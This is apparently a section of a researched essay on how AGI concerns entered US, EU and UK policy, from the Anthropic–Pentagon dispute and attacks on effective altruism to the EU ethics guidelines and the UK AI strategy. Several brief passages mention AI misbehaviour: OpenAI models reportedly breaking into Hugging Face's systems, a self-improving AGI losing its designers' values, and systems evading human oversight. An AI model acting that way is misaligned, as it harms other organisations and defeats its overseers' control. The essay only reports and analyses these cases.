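Trump ordered government agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* called Trump's ban "legally dubious" and reported that a senior Pentagon official had called Amodei a liar with "a God-complex". Officials were divided. Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, called Anthropic's two limits "commonsense policies" in his office's *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (2026). Neither limit concerned AGI, and supporting them required no knowledge of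 effective altruism.

The attacks spread in September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning and several company leaders called for slower development. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Trump called fears of AI a hoax. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that Sacks described groups linked to effective altruism as a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for regulation. Sacks had used the phrase since at least the previous November, when Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported his claim that a $1 billion campaign was turning the public against AI.

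A memo by an outside political adviser to Trump then circulated in the White House, according to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). The adviser claimed that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and preferred "shrimp over families", a reference to some members' concern for animals. He called the family ties between the Amodeis and Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, "the Anthropic knot". The ties were real, and Open Philanthropy had published the main ones in 2017.

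Both Amodeis have denied belonging to the effective altruism movement. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Dario Amodei once advised Open Philanthropy, which suggests he was closer to the movement then than the denials imply, although a person can advise a funder without sharing its philosophy. Both also had an obvious reason to avoid the label after FTX collapsed.

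The movement's organisations answered that their critics had misunderstood it. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, said in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that it would be false to equate the movement with AI safety, since global health had received much more money for many years. Open Philanthropy had said the same of its own spending in 2019. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argued that industry insiders and political groups were promoting the attacks because they wanted AI to stay unregulated, but he accepted that well-funded groups were also spreading warnings about AI and deserved scrutiny.

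Ben Goertzel, who was still trying to build an AGI, sided with the critics. Goertzel (2026) argued in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that Coxon had belonged to an organised network before he joined the laboratories, and that the network had helped to stage his resignation. But he granted that Coxon's fears seemed "heartfelt".

The attacks do not seem to have made the public less worried about AI. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The attacks do show how far the movement's standing had changed since 2017, when hardly anyone outside its circle had an opinion about the OpenAI grant. By 2026 Trump's allies thought the movement well enough known to be worth campaigning against. But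 they had a strong incentive to exaggerate its power, so their attacks are poor evidence that it had determined any policy.

Other critics, such as Williams (2026) in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argue that the movement has grown too close to the AI companies to oppose them, much as Hoffman feared in 2017. The financial ties are now much larger than a $30 million grant. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* quotes an estimate that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Semafor expects Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, to be one of the main channels for the money. Many of Anthropic's staff have promised to give away much of their wealth, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*.

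Coefficient Giving's chief executive told Semafor that "you don't necessarily want" AI companies "regulating themselves". Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that Coefficient Giving also funds work that embarrasses these companies, through its support for Redwood Research, which investigated how OpenAI's models came to break into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. But if the new donations arrive, the budget for such investigations will depend partly on the share prices of the companies being investigated. Open Philanthropy could say in 2017 that it had no financial stake in OpenAI's success, but a funder that relies on gifts of AI company shares will find that harder to say.

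## European and British policy and the AI ethics guidelines, 2016–2021

Most of the officials who heard about AGI in the cases described so far were American. European and British politicians heard the same arguments in the same years. In Brussels they published drafts as well as final texts, so readers can see what happened to a passage about AGI after politicians, companies and academics had argued over it.

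### The European Parliament's report on robots

In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, drafted a report on robots for its legal affairs committee. Her draft, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), mostly concerned who should pay when a robot injures someone, along with driverless cars, drones and care robots. But in an opening clause giving reasons for the resolution, she wrote that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". Unless people prepared for this, she wrote, they might lose control of their own creation and perhaps the ability to "ensure the survival of the species".

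The committee toned this down and changed several related passages. In its January 2017 version, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), it wrote only that AI might surpass people at some point. The full Parliament kept this milder wording in the resolution it adopted on 16 February, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017).

| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Committee report and resolution, early 2017 |
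|---|---|---|
| When AI might surpass people | Within "a few decades" | "In the long-term" |
| What might follow | Loss of control and danger to human survival | Not mentioned |
| Research on risk | Short-term checks on the results of research | Research into "possible long-term risks and opportunities" |
| Human control | No general principle | People should control intelligent machines "at all times" |
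| European robotics agency | Create one | Consider designating one |

The committee removed the most alarming words but added a request for research into long-term risks, which Delvaux's draft had not included. The request is only weak evidence that talk of AGI influenced policy, because it did not mention AGI and long-term risks could include unemployment. The committee was probably not singling out AGI when it cut Delvaux's clause, because it also weakened the plan for an agency and added warnings against "stifling innovation". The full Parliament then deleted a clause about taxing the work of robots but kept the references to Frankenstein's monster and the Golem of Prague, which had been in every version.

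The resolution was not binding. The Parliament can ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose a law, but the Commission can decline, and it did not set up the agency.

### The expert group's draft

In 2018 the Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI to write ethics guidelines and then recommend policies. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was a member. His slides for an event at the European Parliament, *AI at the service of society* (Metzinger, 2019), list 23 of the 52 members as coming from companies, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society, with only four philosophers among them. Jaan Tallinn, who had paid for the Puerto Rico conference and had sat on DeepMind's board, was also a member, so people who worried about AGI had direct access to the drafting.

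The Asilomar AI Principles, which California's legislature had endorsed, also had some indirect influence on European guidelines. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in December 2018, adopted five principles from an academic project called AI4People: do good, do no harm, preserve human agency, be fair and operate transparently. AI4People had drawn these from several earlier lists, including the Asilomar principles. It was looking for what the lists had in common, so it did not include the Asilomar items on superintelligence as a separate principle.

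AGI came up instead in a short section on "potential longer-term concerns". The members warned that this section was "highly controversial" and that they had not agreed on it. They accepted that the dangers it described were speculative and might, from the perspective of the time, be very unlikely. But the harm could be very great, so they thought Europe should spend money on reducing its uncertainty about them. One can accept this argument without predicting when AGI will arrive, or even believing that it will.

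The section gave three examples. The first was artificial consciousness, which could create "large amounts of suffering" in machines. The members noted that laboratories in France, Japan and the United States were already trying to build it. The second was a machine that made its own moral judgements, which would make it hard to hold any person responsible for what it did. The third was an AGI that could build more powerful successors without supervision. The members wrote that it might lose its designers' values in the process, a problem already discussed in MIRI's work and the White House research plan of 2016.

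Metzinger was an obvious source for at least part of this. He had set out his views on the risks of AI in a lecture at the European Parliament in October 2017, which became *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter*. The Parliament published it in the collection *Should we fear artificial intelligence?*. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about risks to humanity's survival, commented on the draft guidelines in January 2019 and worked with Metzinger on new passages. Häggström (2019) wrote on his blog that none of this work reached the final version.

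### What survived, and who objected

The group presented its final guidelines on 8 April 2019, after receiving more than 500 comments on the draft, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The members kept a paragraph on longer-term concerns and recommended regular assessments of them because the possible impact was so high. They dropped the explanation of how a self-improving AGI might lose its values and the call to spend money on the subject. They now put AGI, superintelligence and artificial consciousness in a footnote, writing that some members considered these examples of long-term concerns while many others thought them unrealistic.

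The best account of what happened is *No red lines*, for which Klöver and Fanta interviewed members of the group. They report that Virginia Dignum, an AI ethicist, and Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford, threatened to withdraw if the long-term concerns stayed in. Floridi had led the AI4People project that supplied the group's principles, so his departure would have been embarrassing. His objection was consistent with a 2016 essay, written before he joined the group, in which he argued that true AI was logically possible but utterly implausible.

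Klöver and Fanta relied heavily on Metzinger, who had lost the argument. They do not quote a reply from Dignum or Floridi, or say what Tallinn did. They exaggerate slightly in writing that the long-term section "disappeared completely", since they quote the surviving footnote themselves. Metzinger also exaggerated a little in an opinion piece excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, where he called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and complained that they ignored long-term risks.

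His complaint was probably sincere. He told Klöver and Fanta that the scenarios were very unlikely but that people should not ignore them, which suggests he wanted to be accurate rather than frightening. He had no AGI company to promote. He also told the Parliament and the press that the guidelines were better than anything China or the United States had produced, although dismissing them entirely would have helped his case.

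Metzinger also lost an argument about near-term problems. The group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to propose "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit. After several workshops, they listed autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that conceal that they are AI. Industry members pressed the group to remove "red lines" and "non-negotiable", and the final text contains neither.

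Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC said the members from industry wanted to play down the risks of AI. She singled out Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who ran the technology lobby DigitalEurope and declined to comment. In DigitalEurope's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), Bonefeld-Dahl called the result "a breakthrough" because such a diverse group had reached it.

According to these accounts, two ethicists led the opposition to the passage on AGI, while companies led the opposition to firm limits on existing uses of AI. The industry members of the group, who included people from Google, Nokia and IBM, seem to have preferred less talk of risk of any kind. They apparently did not take the opportunity in Brussels to distract people from present dangers with distant ones, a tactic that critics often suspect the technology industry of using.

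Metzinger remained unhappy with the Commission after it published a White Paper on AI in February 2020. Two months later, he and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher from the group, complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had not listened to its own experts. But in April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, which would ban public authorities from scoring citizens and restrict the police's use of live facial recognition in public places. The proposal brought back two subjects from Metzinger's list of red lines, though not AGI.

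The final AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Its preamble mentions problems of controlling such models and aligning them with human intentions. Legislators added these duties after they had seen from ChatGPT what general-purpose models could do, so the duties are poor evidence that talk of artificial general intelligence in 2018 influenced the Act.

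### Britain changes its tone

In April 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*. The committee wrote that many hopes and fears about AI were out of touch with reality. It had discussed superintelligent machines, but concluded that the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing".

The peers proposed five principles for a code on AI. AI should serve the common good, be fair and intelligible, and respect people's data rights. Everyone should have the right to an education that would let them flourish alongside AI, and nobody should give it the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive" people. Someone who feared superintelligence could support the last principle, but it applied just as well to weapons and fraud. The UK government's later *Government Response to the House of Lords Select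 Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, written during the COVID-19 pandemic, was equally concerned with ordinary problems. It stressed the need to teach the public about AI and how it uses their data.

In September 2021 the British government said in a national strategy that it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the unforeseeable changes this would mean for Britain and the world. It accepted that AGI might seem like science fiction, but said that concern about the safety of such systems was not confined to the fringes of the field. Three years earlier, Oren Etzioni had said that it was.

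The government did not say who proposed this wording. "Non-aligned" is a term from AI safety research, and an official thinking only about jobs or privacy would have been unlikely to use it. Nick Bostrom's institute in Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and DeepMind in London had all spent years discussing how to control advanced AI. The drafters could have got the idea from any of them, or from a civil servant who had read a book on the subject.

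Concern about AGI was almost certainly not the reason the UK government wrote its *National AI Strategy*. The University of Birmingham traced the strategy to a 2017 report on expanding the British AI industry and to a "roadmap" by the AI Council, a group of outside advisers to the government. The strategy's section on "AI risk, safety, and long-term development" takes up about two pages near the end, and most of the rest covers subjects such as skills, data, finance, trade and regulation.

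Under the section's instructions, the Office for AI, a small unit shared by two ministries, would coordinate work across government to assess long-term risks. It would also consider whether the government had enough technical expertise and whether research infrastructure would help. Officials would work with the security services to treat both narrow and "more general AI" as "a top-level security issue". This was firmer than the White House's 2016 recommendation to watch for milestones, because it made a named office responsible. But the promises on long-term risk were only to assess and coordinate, and had no dedicated budget.

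The government's next major policy paper, published in July 2022, gave little sign that AGI had become a priority. In it, the government said it would ask regulators to focus on high-risk concerns rather than "hypothetical or low risks". Officials could follow that advice and still take AGI seriously, but a regulator would probably have read it as permission to ignore AGI.

Substantial action came only after ChatGPT. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models, and that November it turned the taskforce into an AI safety institute. The strategy may have made this easier by showing that a government could discuss AGI without embarrassment. But it doesn't explain the timing, because the government did little in the year and a half after publishing it. AGI has since become a normal topic in Westminster. The House of Lords Library prepared a briefing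 for a debate on autonomous AI after the head of MI5, the domestic security service, warned of systems that "may evade human oversight and control".

### How common such passages were

The Parliament, the expert group and the British government are included here because AGI came up in their documents, so they are a biased sample. In its national strategy of November 2018, the German government mentioned the idea only to set it aside, and said it would concentrate on "weak", or narrow, AI. Canada had launched the first national AI strategy in 2017 to fund research institutes and attract scientists. The AI principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in May 2019 do not mention AGI.

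*The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, analysed 84 documents from around the world and grouped their contents into eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 of the documents, justice and fairness in 68, and privacy in 47. None of the principles concerned AGI, but the study did not count mentions of it, so a few documents may have raised it under a heading such as preventing harm.

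Thilo Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020) compared 22 major guidelines and found that they rarely or never discussed the danger of a malevolent AGI. They also neglected several subjects that critics of AGI talk often raise, including political abuse of AI, the lack of diversity among the people who build it, and its hidden social and environmental costs.

*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard, mapped 36 sets of principles from governments, companies and campaigners and found eight common themes, such as privacy, accountability and human control. About a third of the documents asked developers to consider long-term effects. That figure is an upper limit on interest in AGI, because a long-term effect could also be a slow change in the job market.

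The European Parliamentary Research Service's *The ethics of artificial intelligence* (2020) also compared the main frameworks. It highlighted gaps in how they addressed the fair sharing of benefits, the assignment of responsibility, the exploitation of workers, energy use and less certain effects such as those on human relationships. It did not list AGI as a gap.

The surveys overlap, so they do not independently confirm one another. A code for products already on sale also has little reason to discuss AGI, whatever its writers think of the idea. Even so, AGI was clearly a minor subject in the formal ethics documents of these years, though people who read only the passages from Brussels and London could easily think otherwise.

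### Whether AGI crowded out nearer problems

Some researchers feared that attention to AGI came at the expense of people whom AI was already harming. Kate Crawford, who later co-founded the AI Now Institute, argued in The New York Times in June 2016 that the people most worried about superintelligence tended to be affluent white men, for whom a superior machine might well be the biggest threat. For people who already faced discrimination, she wrote, "the threats are here". She cited biased software in policing and job advertising.

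Critics still make versions of this argument. In *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives*, a paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but think that "outsized attention" to AGI and superintelligence weakens the governance of powerful models that already exist. In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) suggests that people may keep discussing AGI partly because it serves companies' business motives and partly because of films. He also classes language models with chess programs as single-domain systems, which is hard to defend now that one model can translate, write software and prove theorems.

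Attention to AGI could displace other concerns in three ways. Officials could write rules about AGI instead of bias, funders could move money from work on bias to work on AGI, or the public could stop caring about present harms.

Talk of AGI does not appear to have displaced nearer problems in the written guidelines of the period. The guidelines discussed fairness, privacy and transparency extensively, and in the EU's expert group, two people who worked on nearer problems insisted that the group cut its passage on AGI. The guidelines covered labour less well, and both Hagendorff and the Parliament's researchers found gaps in how they treated workers. But the guidelines hardly discussed AGI either, so it can't have displaced labour.

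The evidence is less clear on whether AI safety drew money away from work on problems such as biased software. A donor to Bostrom's institute could have funded that work instead. But Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety largely because they feared advanced AI, and without that fear they might not have given to anything connected with AI.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich, reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a potential catastrophe, described its immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or described its benefits. They then asked how worried participants were about catastrophic risks and about immediate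 harms.

Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Whatever they had read, participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence that people don't divide a fixed amount of worry between the two.

The experiments are weaker evidence about the early period. Hoes and Gilardi measured public concern after 2022, when participants could already have heard a great deal about both kinds of risk. Reading a few headlines is also different from years of news coverage. Survey participants can say they are "very concerned" about every risk, whereas parliamentary committees have limited time and funders have limited money. If attention to AGI displaced other work before ChatGPT, it would probably have done so among funders, officials and researchers, whom this design could not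 test.

Some researchers thought the two camps had no need to quarrel. In 2016 the White House had argued that near-term policy would be the same either way. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge made a similar argument in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). They pointed out that reliable software and capable public institutions would help with both sets of problems, and that choices about present systems would affect later ones. For example, a rule that lets outsiders inspect software for bias would also create inspectors who could examine a more dangerous system.

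Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four separate differences. People may disagree about whether to study existing or future capabilities, whether to look at immediate or distant effects, how much certainty to demand, and how extreme an outcome has to be before it deserves priority. A study of how the recommendation software of 2020 might damage democracy over fifty years, for instance, could be called near-term because the software already existed, or long-term because the damage would take decades.

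This is a useful way to sort research projects, but it doesn't remove the political dispute. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) recommends separating the assessment of a particular risk from the politics of risk. Someone may think AGI deserves study and still object to rich technology companies defining the problem. Others may dismiss AGI for a bad reason, such as the existence of more urgent problems, which has no bearing on whether AGI is dangerous.

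The expert group in Brussels heard concerns about AGI and calls for red lines, and could have acted on both. The passage on AGI took up less than a page, so the group did not have to remove the red lines to make room for it. Metzinger had argued for both, but the final guidelines contained neither in the form he wanted.
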